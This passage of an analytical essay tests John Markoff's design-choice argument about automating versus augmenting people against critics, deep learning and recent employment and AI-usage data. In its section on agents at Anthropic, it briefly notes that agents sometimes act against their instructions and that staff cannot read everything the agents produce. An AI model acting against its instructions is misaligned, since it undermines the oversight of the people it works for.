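The conflict with premise 4 is less direct, because the passage is about how people use machines and premise 4 is about how people design them. A designer chooses to build a document-reading tool for lawyers, and the law firm then decides how many lawyers to keep. Markoff could have made this distinction without contradicting himself. But if employers will inevitably use whatever can replace workers, the designer's only real power is to refuse to build it, and Markoff did not expect many refusals. On page 91 he writes that it would be "truly remarkable" if any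 Silicon Valley company rejected a profitable technology for ethical reasons. He told Bishop that "it's a designer's choice", and later in the same conversation said he was sure that economics would ultimately push people out of Amazon's supply chain.

The charge of contradiction holds if Markoff means that designers determine the outcome, but not if he means only that they have some influence, mostly where keeping people costs about as much as replacing them. Miles wrote a hostile review but thought the point about design choice was the strongest and freshest argument in the book.

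One of Markoff's hopeful examples shows how little an engineer may be able to decide. Alex Vardakostas, who started Momentum Machines, was building a machine to make the perfect hamburger. People would still serve the food, but each for no more than two years, while the company supported their schooling so that they could move on to more skilled work. The plan was generous, but Vardakostas could make it because he was the employer. An engineer on his payroll could not have offered the servers anything, and the machine does the cook's job whatever the servers are offered.

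Competition further limits the choice between AI and IA, as Afflictor argued about the United States and China. The blog compared a race over robots to the militarization of America, which was largely unmilitary before the Second World War and has been heavily armed ever since. The objection applies at least as well to companies. If one grocery chain keeps its forklift drivers and a rival automates more cheaply, the first chain has to cut its costs, find customers who will pay extra, or shrink, whatever its engineers believe.

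One decent reply is that competition does not always favour the machine. Markoff asked his Seattle audience how many of them would go to a Starbucks without people, and only a few raised their hands. He thought a machine could probably make a latte as good as a barista's, but that customers come for the human contact. Another decent reply is that a rule binding every competitor removes the penalty for restraint, which is why governments negotiate arms limits instead of disarming alone. Such a rule would leave much of the decision to legislators, which fits the view in *Do we still matter?* that the choice is political. Miles complained that Markoff never mentions what governments might do.

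### Goldberg's alternative

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley engineering professor who works on robots, gave the fullest response from a technologist in the Nature review of 15 October 2015. He thought Markoff had made a strong case that the success of AI will depend on advances in IA, partly because robots' abilities are so uneven. Precise spot welding is easy for them but clearing a dinner table is very hard, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Goldberg attributed this mostly to friction and collisions, which make the path of a coffee mug pushed across a table harder to predict than the path of a comet. A robot with these gaps needs people around it, and they need a good way to work with it. If AI depends on IA in this way, and IA's successes came out of AI research, it is odd to call the two rivals.

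Goldberg found a similar conclusion in the third book under review, *Our Robots, Ourselves* by David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT who has also built undersea robots. Mindell attacks three myths. The first is that technology progresses from people working on site to people working remotely and then to autonomous robots. The second is that machines take over human jobs one for one, when automation usually changes a task and often makes it more complex. The third is the "myth of full autonomy". A machine may run by itself for a while, but it always reflects its makers' intentions and assumptions.

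Goldberg retells one of Mindell's stories. In 1977 the oceanographer Robert Ballard and the microbiologist Holger Jannasch found a field of vents on the sea floor while diving in a submersible. Ballard looked out of the window, then noticed that Jannasch had his back to it and was watching the camera feed because the view was better. Ballard realised that they could have watched the same feed in comfort from the surface. A robot submarine would take the scientists out of the water, but they would still be doing the exploring.

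Mindell and Markoff want engineers to build much the same things, and Goldberg says both see designing interfaces that keep humans in the loop as the hardest challenge. But Mindell's reasoning counts against premise 2. According to Penguin Random House's summary, he argues that stark lines between manual and automated do not help us understand robots. Markoff's sorting of machines relies on such a line. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that the real frontier was collaboration, with different levels of autonomy at different moments and a human operator in control. He told MIT News that total automation was not the logical endpoint for cars, citing 40 years of examples.

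The argument that full autonomy is a myth is a useful correction for anyone who forgets that people design machines. It is less helpful to the people Markoff was worried about, because a taxi driver replaced by a car without a steering wheel is out of work even if the car is built on its designers' assumptions.

Goldberg's own proposal was *multiplicity*, his term for systems in which diverse groups of people and machines work together to solve difficult problems. He wrote in Nature that it thrives "at the intersection of AI and IA". He had been promoting the idea since the start of the year as a replacement for talk of the singularity. In *Will machines make better decisions than humans?*, Goldberg (2015) emphasised the diversity. He and his colleagues had shown that surgical robots could learn repetitive parts of an operation from varied examples by human surgeons, and he thought Google's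 cars needed the same variety.

Goldberg, in *Forget Singularity, let's talk Multiplicity*, gave Google's search engine, Wikipedia and the Google Car as examples of multiplicity. Google search and the Google Car are Markoff's clearest cases of IA and AI respectively. Since multiplicity includes both, it replaces Markoff's division rather than repairing it. The new question is how many people contribute to a system and how varied they are. This describes the engineering better, because PageRank pools the judgements of people who make web pages and the car learns from people who drive.

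Goldberg's definition of multiplicity doesn't cover what happens to the people involved afterwards. Surgeons who supply examples for a robot to learn from might keep operating with its help or might be training their replacement, and both cases would count as multiplicity. People also might not know that they are contributing. Markoff mentions critics who accused PageRank of siphoning off the intellectual labour of vast numbers of unwitting people, and Goldberg's definition would count those people as working together with the machines.

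## How the argument reads after deep learning and large language models

In 2015, the year the book came out, Markoff wrote in an essay on slaves, masters and partners that he saw no evidence that machines able to "think in a human sense" were close, though he expected AI to imitate much of what people do. In January 2016 he told Robohub that reasoning systems were "still making baby steps". He borrowed a comparison from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which a man climbing a tree reports steady progress towards the moon until he reaches the top. Markoff had also just watched a robotics contest where the robots kept falling over and most could not open a door.

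Two months later AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and some people in Silicon Valley thought real thinking machines were about to arrive. In *When Is the Singularity?*, Markoff (2016) told New York Times readers that it would probably not come in their lifetimes. He gave three reasons. Biologists did not understand intelligence well enough to give computers a model to copy. AI researchers had long overpromised, going back to a 1958 report that the Navy would build a "thinking machine" from Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks in about a year, for $100,000. And Moore's law seemed about to stall.

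It is too early to judge the forecast, since most of its readers are still alive, but the first two reasons have held up badly. Deep learning, which trains networks with many adjustable numbers on data instead of using hand-written rules, did not depend on biologists first explaining the brain. It descends from work like Rosenblatt's, so one of Markoff's examples of hype was an early, badly oversold version of a method that later worked. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of AI and employment by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), reports that AI scores on software engineering tests rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was reporting that its AI model Claude worked on its own for hours at a time. People can argue about whether any of this is thinking in a human sense, but these advances were more than baby steps.

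Ken Goldberg had also found the expectations of 2015 exaggerated and worried that they would end in another slump. After large models arrived, he still thought expectations for robots were exaggerated. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that robotics had deep unsolved problems and that a bubble might burst. His case is stronger than Markoff's because success with text and code does not by itself solve the problems of friction and collisions, which Goldberg had blamed for robots' clumsiness.

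### McCarthy as an emblem

Obsidian Rook pointed out in 2017 that the success of deep learning doesn't fit the roles Markoff assigns in his story. The reviewer credits Markoff with dividing AI research into two approaches. McCarthy wanted to find the algorithms behind intelligence, while other researchers built systems that adapt and learn, which is the approach that works today. Markoff wants to tell a story in which IA wins early and AI, in his narrow sense, is winning now. But in the reviewer's account "McCarthy lost twice", first to Engelbart and then to the learning approach. The reviewer suggests a possible third defeat, because McCarthy at first disdained personal computers. He preferred his own idea of time-sharing, in which many people use one large machine.

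This weakens Markoff's story more than his argument. He divides the traditions by what their members were trying to build, and a trained network can replace a person as well as a hand-written program can. The reviewer's other complaint, that nobody knows how the learned systems work, is more of a problem for the design-choice claim. Markoff had compared a computer to a hammer, a tool with the qualities its makers gave it. The makers of a learned system choose the data, the network and the score that training should improve, but they do not choose everything the system does.

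Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, explained how this happens on Emerson Collective's 2023 podcast *Technically Optimistic*. Markoff appears in the same episode, but Venkatasubramanian was not discussing his book. Students learn to judge a model by counting its mistakes, which sounds neutral. But if 95 of the 100 people in the data belong to one group, a model that is right about all of them and wrong about the other five still scores 95%. The engineers never decided to ignore the minority, but they chose a score that allows it. Venkatasubramanian rejects the common saying that AI systems embody their authors' values, because most authors have not thought about which values they are putting in.

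Markoff had acknowledged that designers can make decisions without realising it, so he could accept most of this. Designers of learned systems can still decide whether a product leaves a person something to do, but they have less control over how the system does the rest.

### High automation with a person in control

Markoff returned to the subject in "A Case for Cooperation Between Machines and Humans", a profile of Ben Shneiderman. The New York Times published it on 22 May 2020, according to the University of Maryland's *Shneiderman's human-computer interaction advocacy profiled in The New York Times*, and the NZ Herald republished it. Markoff retold the story of the two laboratories but now added that companies and academics had been trying to bring the fields back together under names such as "human-centered" AI.

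Engineers usually describe automation on a single scale. The Society of Automotive Engineers, for example, rates cars from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car does. On such a scale, more automation always means less control for the driver. Shneiderman proposed separate scales for how much the machine does and how much control the person has, so that a design can score high on both. He wanted designers to aim for this in nearly every case. His example of high automation with too little human control was MCAS, the flight-control software that investigators blamed for the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max jets. Its designers believed it could not fail, he wrote, so the manual did not mention it and nobody trained the pilots to override it.

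Missy Cummings, who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, told Markoff that the two-dimensional model was not new. She thought the right amount of collaboration depends on the uncertainty and the stakes of the situation. Nuclear reactors are highly automated because a person may be too slow to push in the control rods. Shneiderman had already made an exception for control rods, so the two disagree less than it sounds, though Cummings gives a reason for the exceptions that he mostly lists.

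The two scales improve on the book's second premise, that each technology belongs to either AI or IA. Toyota's "guardian angel" no longer has to be classed as one or the other, because it can score high on both scales.

### Markoff on ChatGPT

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Markoff told Emerson Collective that *Machines of Loving Grace* "now seems like ancient history". He still held its main claim, that engineers can design people into systems or out of them, and said which they would do was "completely up in the air". His test case was the call centre, where a company can use the technology to make the operators smarter or to get rid of them.

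Markoff was using language models himself to augment his writing, but he checked everything. When he asked ChatGPT for a biography of Phil Taubman, a former Washington bureau chief of the New York Times, it produced a short paragraph with four claims, all wrong. He was more dismissive of the first agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little or no human direction, and called them "dancing dogs", good demonstrations of things that did not work yet. He also mentioned an old offer to buy dinner in Palo Alto if a driverless car picked him up in San Francisco and took him there. He had not had to pay, but thought it would be "nip and tuck".

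Markoff said he could not predict what would happen, and cited an example from his own career. In 1993 he had described the World Wide Web as a map to the buried treasures of the information age. He meant information, but within two years the treasure had turned out to be commerce.

### One model in several roles

A large language model, a deep-learning system trained on vast amounts of text, can converse, write and program. It is harder to place in Markoff's AI–IA division than any machine in the book, including PageRank and the driverless car, which stayed on the side where he had put them. A lawyer can ask a model what a clause means, work through ten drafts of a letter with it, or give it a folder of contracts and come back later for a finished report. Markoff would call the first two uses IA and the third AI in the narrow sense, but the model is the same each time, and the lawyer chooses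 how to use it.

Some figures in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, bear directly on Markoff's book, though they weren't collected to test it. The June 2026 report compared Anthropic's ordinary chat products with Claude Code, a product built for longer tasks. The typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but only one prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of that gap came from people handing over more of the same tasks. Claude Code users more often choose the strongest models, but the gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only conversations with one class of model, Sonnet.

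This gives some support to the design-choice claim. The people who build a product around a model seem to have some influence over whether it assists or replaces people, though those who train the model do not settle the matter. The extent of that influence is unclear, because someone who wants to hand over a whole task will tend to pick a product that makes doing so easy.

The Index also measures roughly this division between automation and augmentation. Anthropic's classifier counts a conversation as automation if the user gives an order ("translate this document") or mostly sends back corrections. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something, or wants to learn. In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai website were augmentation and 45% were automation. In the previous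 report, automation was slightly ahead. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported an augmentation share of 53% for February 2026.

So the two uses are roughly even on the website, where people chat with Claude. But among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, Anthropic classed 77% of uses as automation in September 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported that this share had fallen sharply by February, and PPC Land attributed the drop to a change in how the workflows are classified. Customer service, Markoff's test case, is common among these business uses, including automated support for payments and billing. This is some evidence that companies are designing the operators out, though it does not show how many have lost their jobs.

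Anthropic's categories do not quite match Markoff's. Anthropic would classify telling Claude to make an email more casual as automation, but the person giving the instruction is still clearly in charge of the email. Users also seem to want both collaboration and automation. When Anthropic asked about 9,700 of them in 2026 what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, over half hoped to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts.

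### Agents at Anthropic

The labels are hard to apply to a company that gives much of its work to agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. Junior technical positions also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and managers looked more for judgement and less for technical expertise.

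The agents augmented the company's existing staff on a scale Engelbart would have welcomed. But they may have been AI in the narrow sense, a replacement for people, to the junior programmers the company might otherwise have hired. How many of those programmers lost out depends on total hiring, because a company that hires more people overall can take on just as many juniors even if they make up a smaller share of new hires.

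The same study found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, which makes it difficult to keep a human in the loop. They have started building tools to keep track of it instead. Their control is like a manager's over a large department, which is weaker than a surgeon's over a surgical robot. Agents that act against their instructions are a further problem, which neither "AI" in the narrow sense nor "IA" describes.

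### Young workers

The employment study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues provides the best evidence on whether replacing workers and assisting them have different effects on jobs. They used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, split them into five groups, and compared the groups' employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

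Overall they found no sign of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people for these jobs rather than dismissing them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found the same in interviews at 58 companies that use Claude.

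Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly automate tasks with Claude from those where they mostly work alongside it. For the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. Growth was not similarly lower in occupations where people worked alongside Claude more, and for workers in their forties it was slightly higher.

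This looks like good support for premise 3, that AI in the narrow sense displaces people and IA does not. The support is stronger than the clerks example would suggest, because in that example the tool and the machine eliminated the same number of jobs. One possible reason is that AI replaces knowledge people can get from a textbook, which is most of what a graduate has to offer, and assists knowledge that comes from experience. If so, Markoff's legal software, which helped the lawyer in charge and replaced the people under them, was an early example of this effect.

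The authors do not claim that AI caused the gap, and there are good reasons for caution. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many people in each occupation went to college halves the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

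### The question under other names

Economists had already revived the choice between replacing and assisting people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that researchers had focused too much on machines that imitate humans, the goal Alan Turing set with his test. A machine that does a worker's job lowers the worker's bargaining power, and wealth and influence pass to whoever owns the machine. The trap is that people who lose power have no good way to regain it. Augmentation keeps workers indispensable, so they can insist on a share of the gains.

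That is close to Markoff's view, but it better explains why it matters who keeps a role. Brynjolfsson also gave more weight to incentives, arguing that engineers, executives and governments all have reasons to automate too much, including an American tax system that taxes labour more heavily than capital. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed that governments even out those taxes and fund research into technology that complements workers. These proposals give some idea of what governments might do, which the reviewer Miles had found missing from Markoff's book. They are closer to the book's final pages, where Markoff blames the economic system more than the technology, than to his appeals to individual designers.

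In October 2024, Dario Amodei published an essay with the same title as the book, about how much good powerful AI could do. A Hoover Institution text attributes the phrase "machines of loving grace" to Amodei, without mentioning Brautigan or Markoff. It contrasts those who urge people to accept such machines with the journalist Garrison Lovely, who is writing a book about the race to replace us, and says that this binary of machines and humans is misleading. The text argues that what becomes of AI will depend on "the uses that humans design", a view close to Markoff's in 2015.
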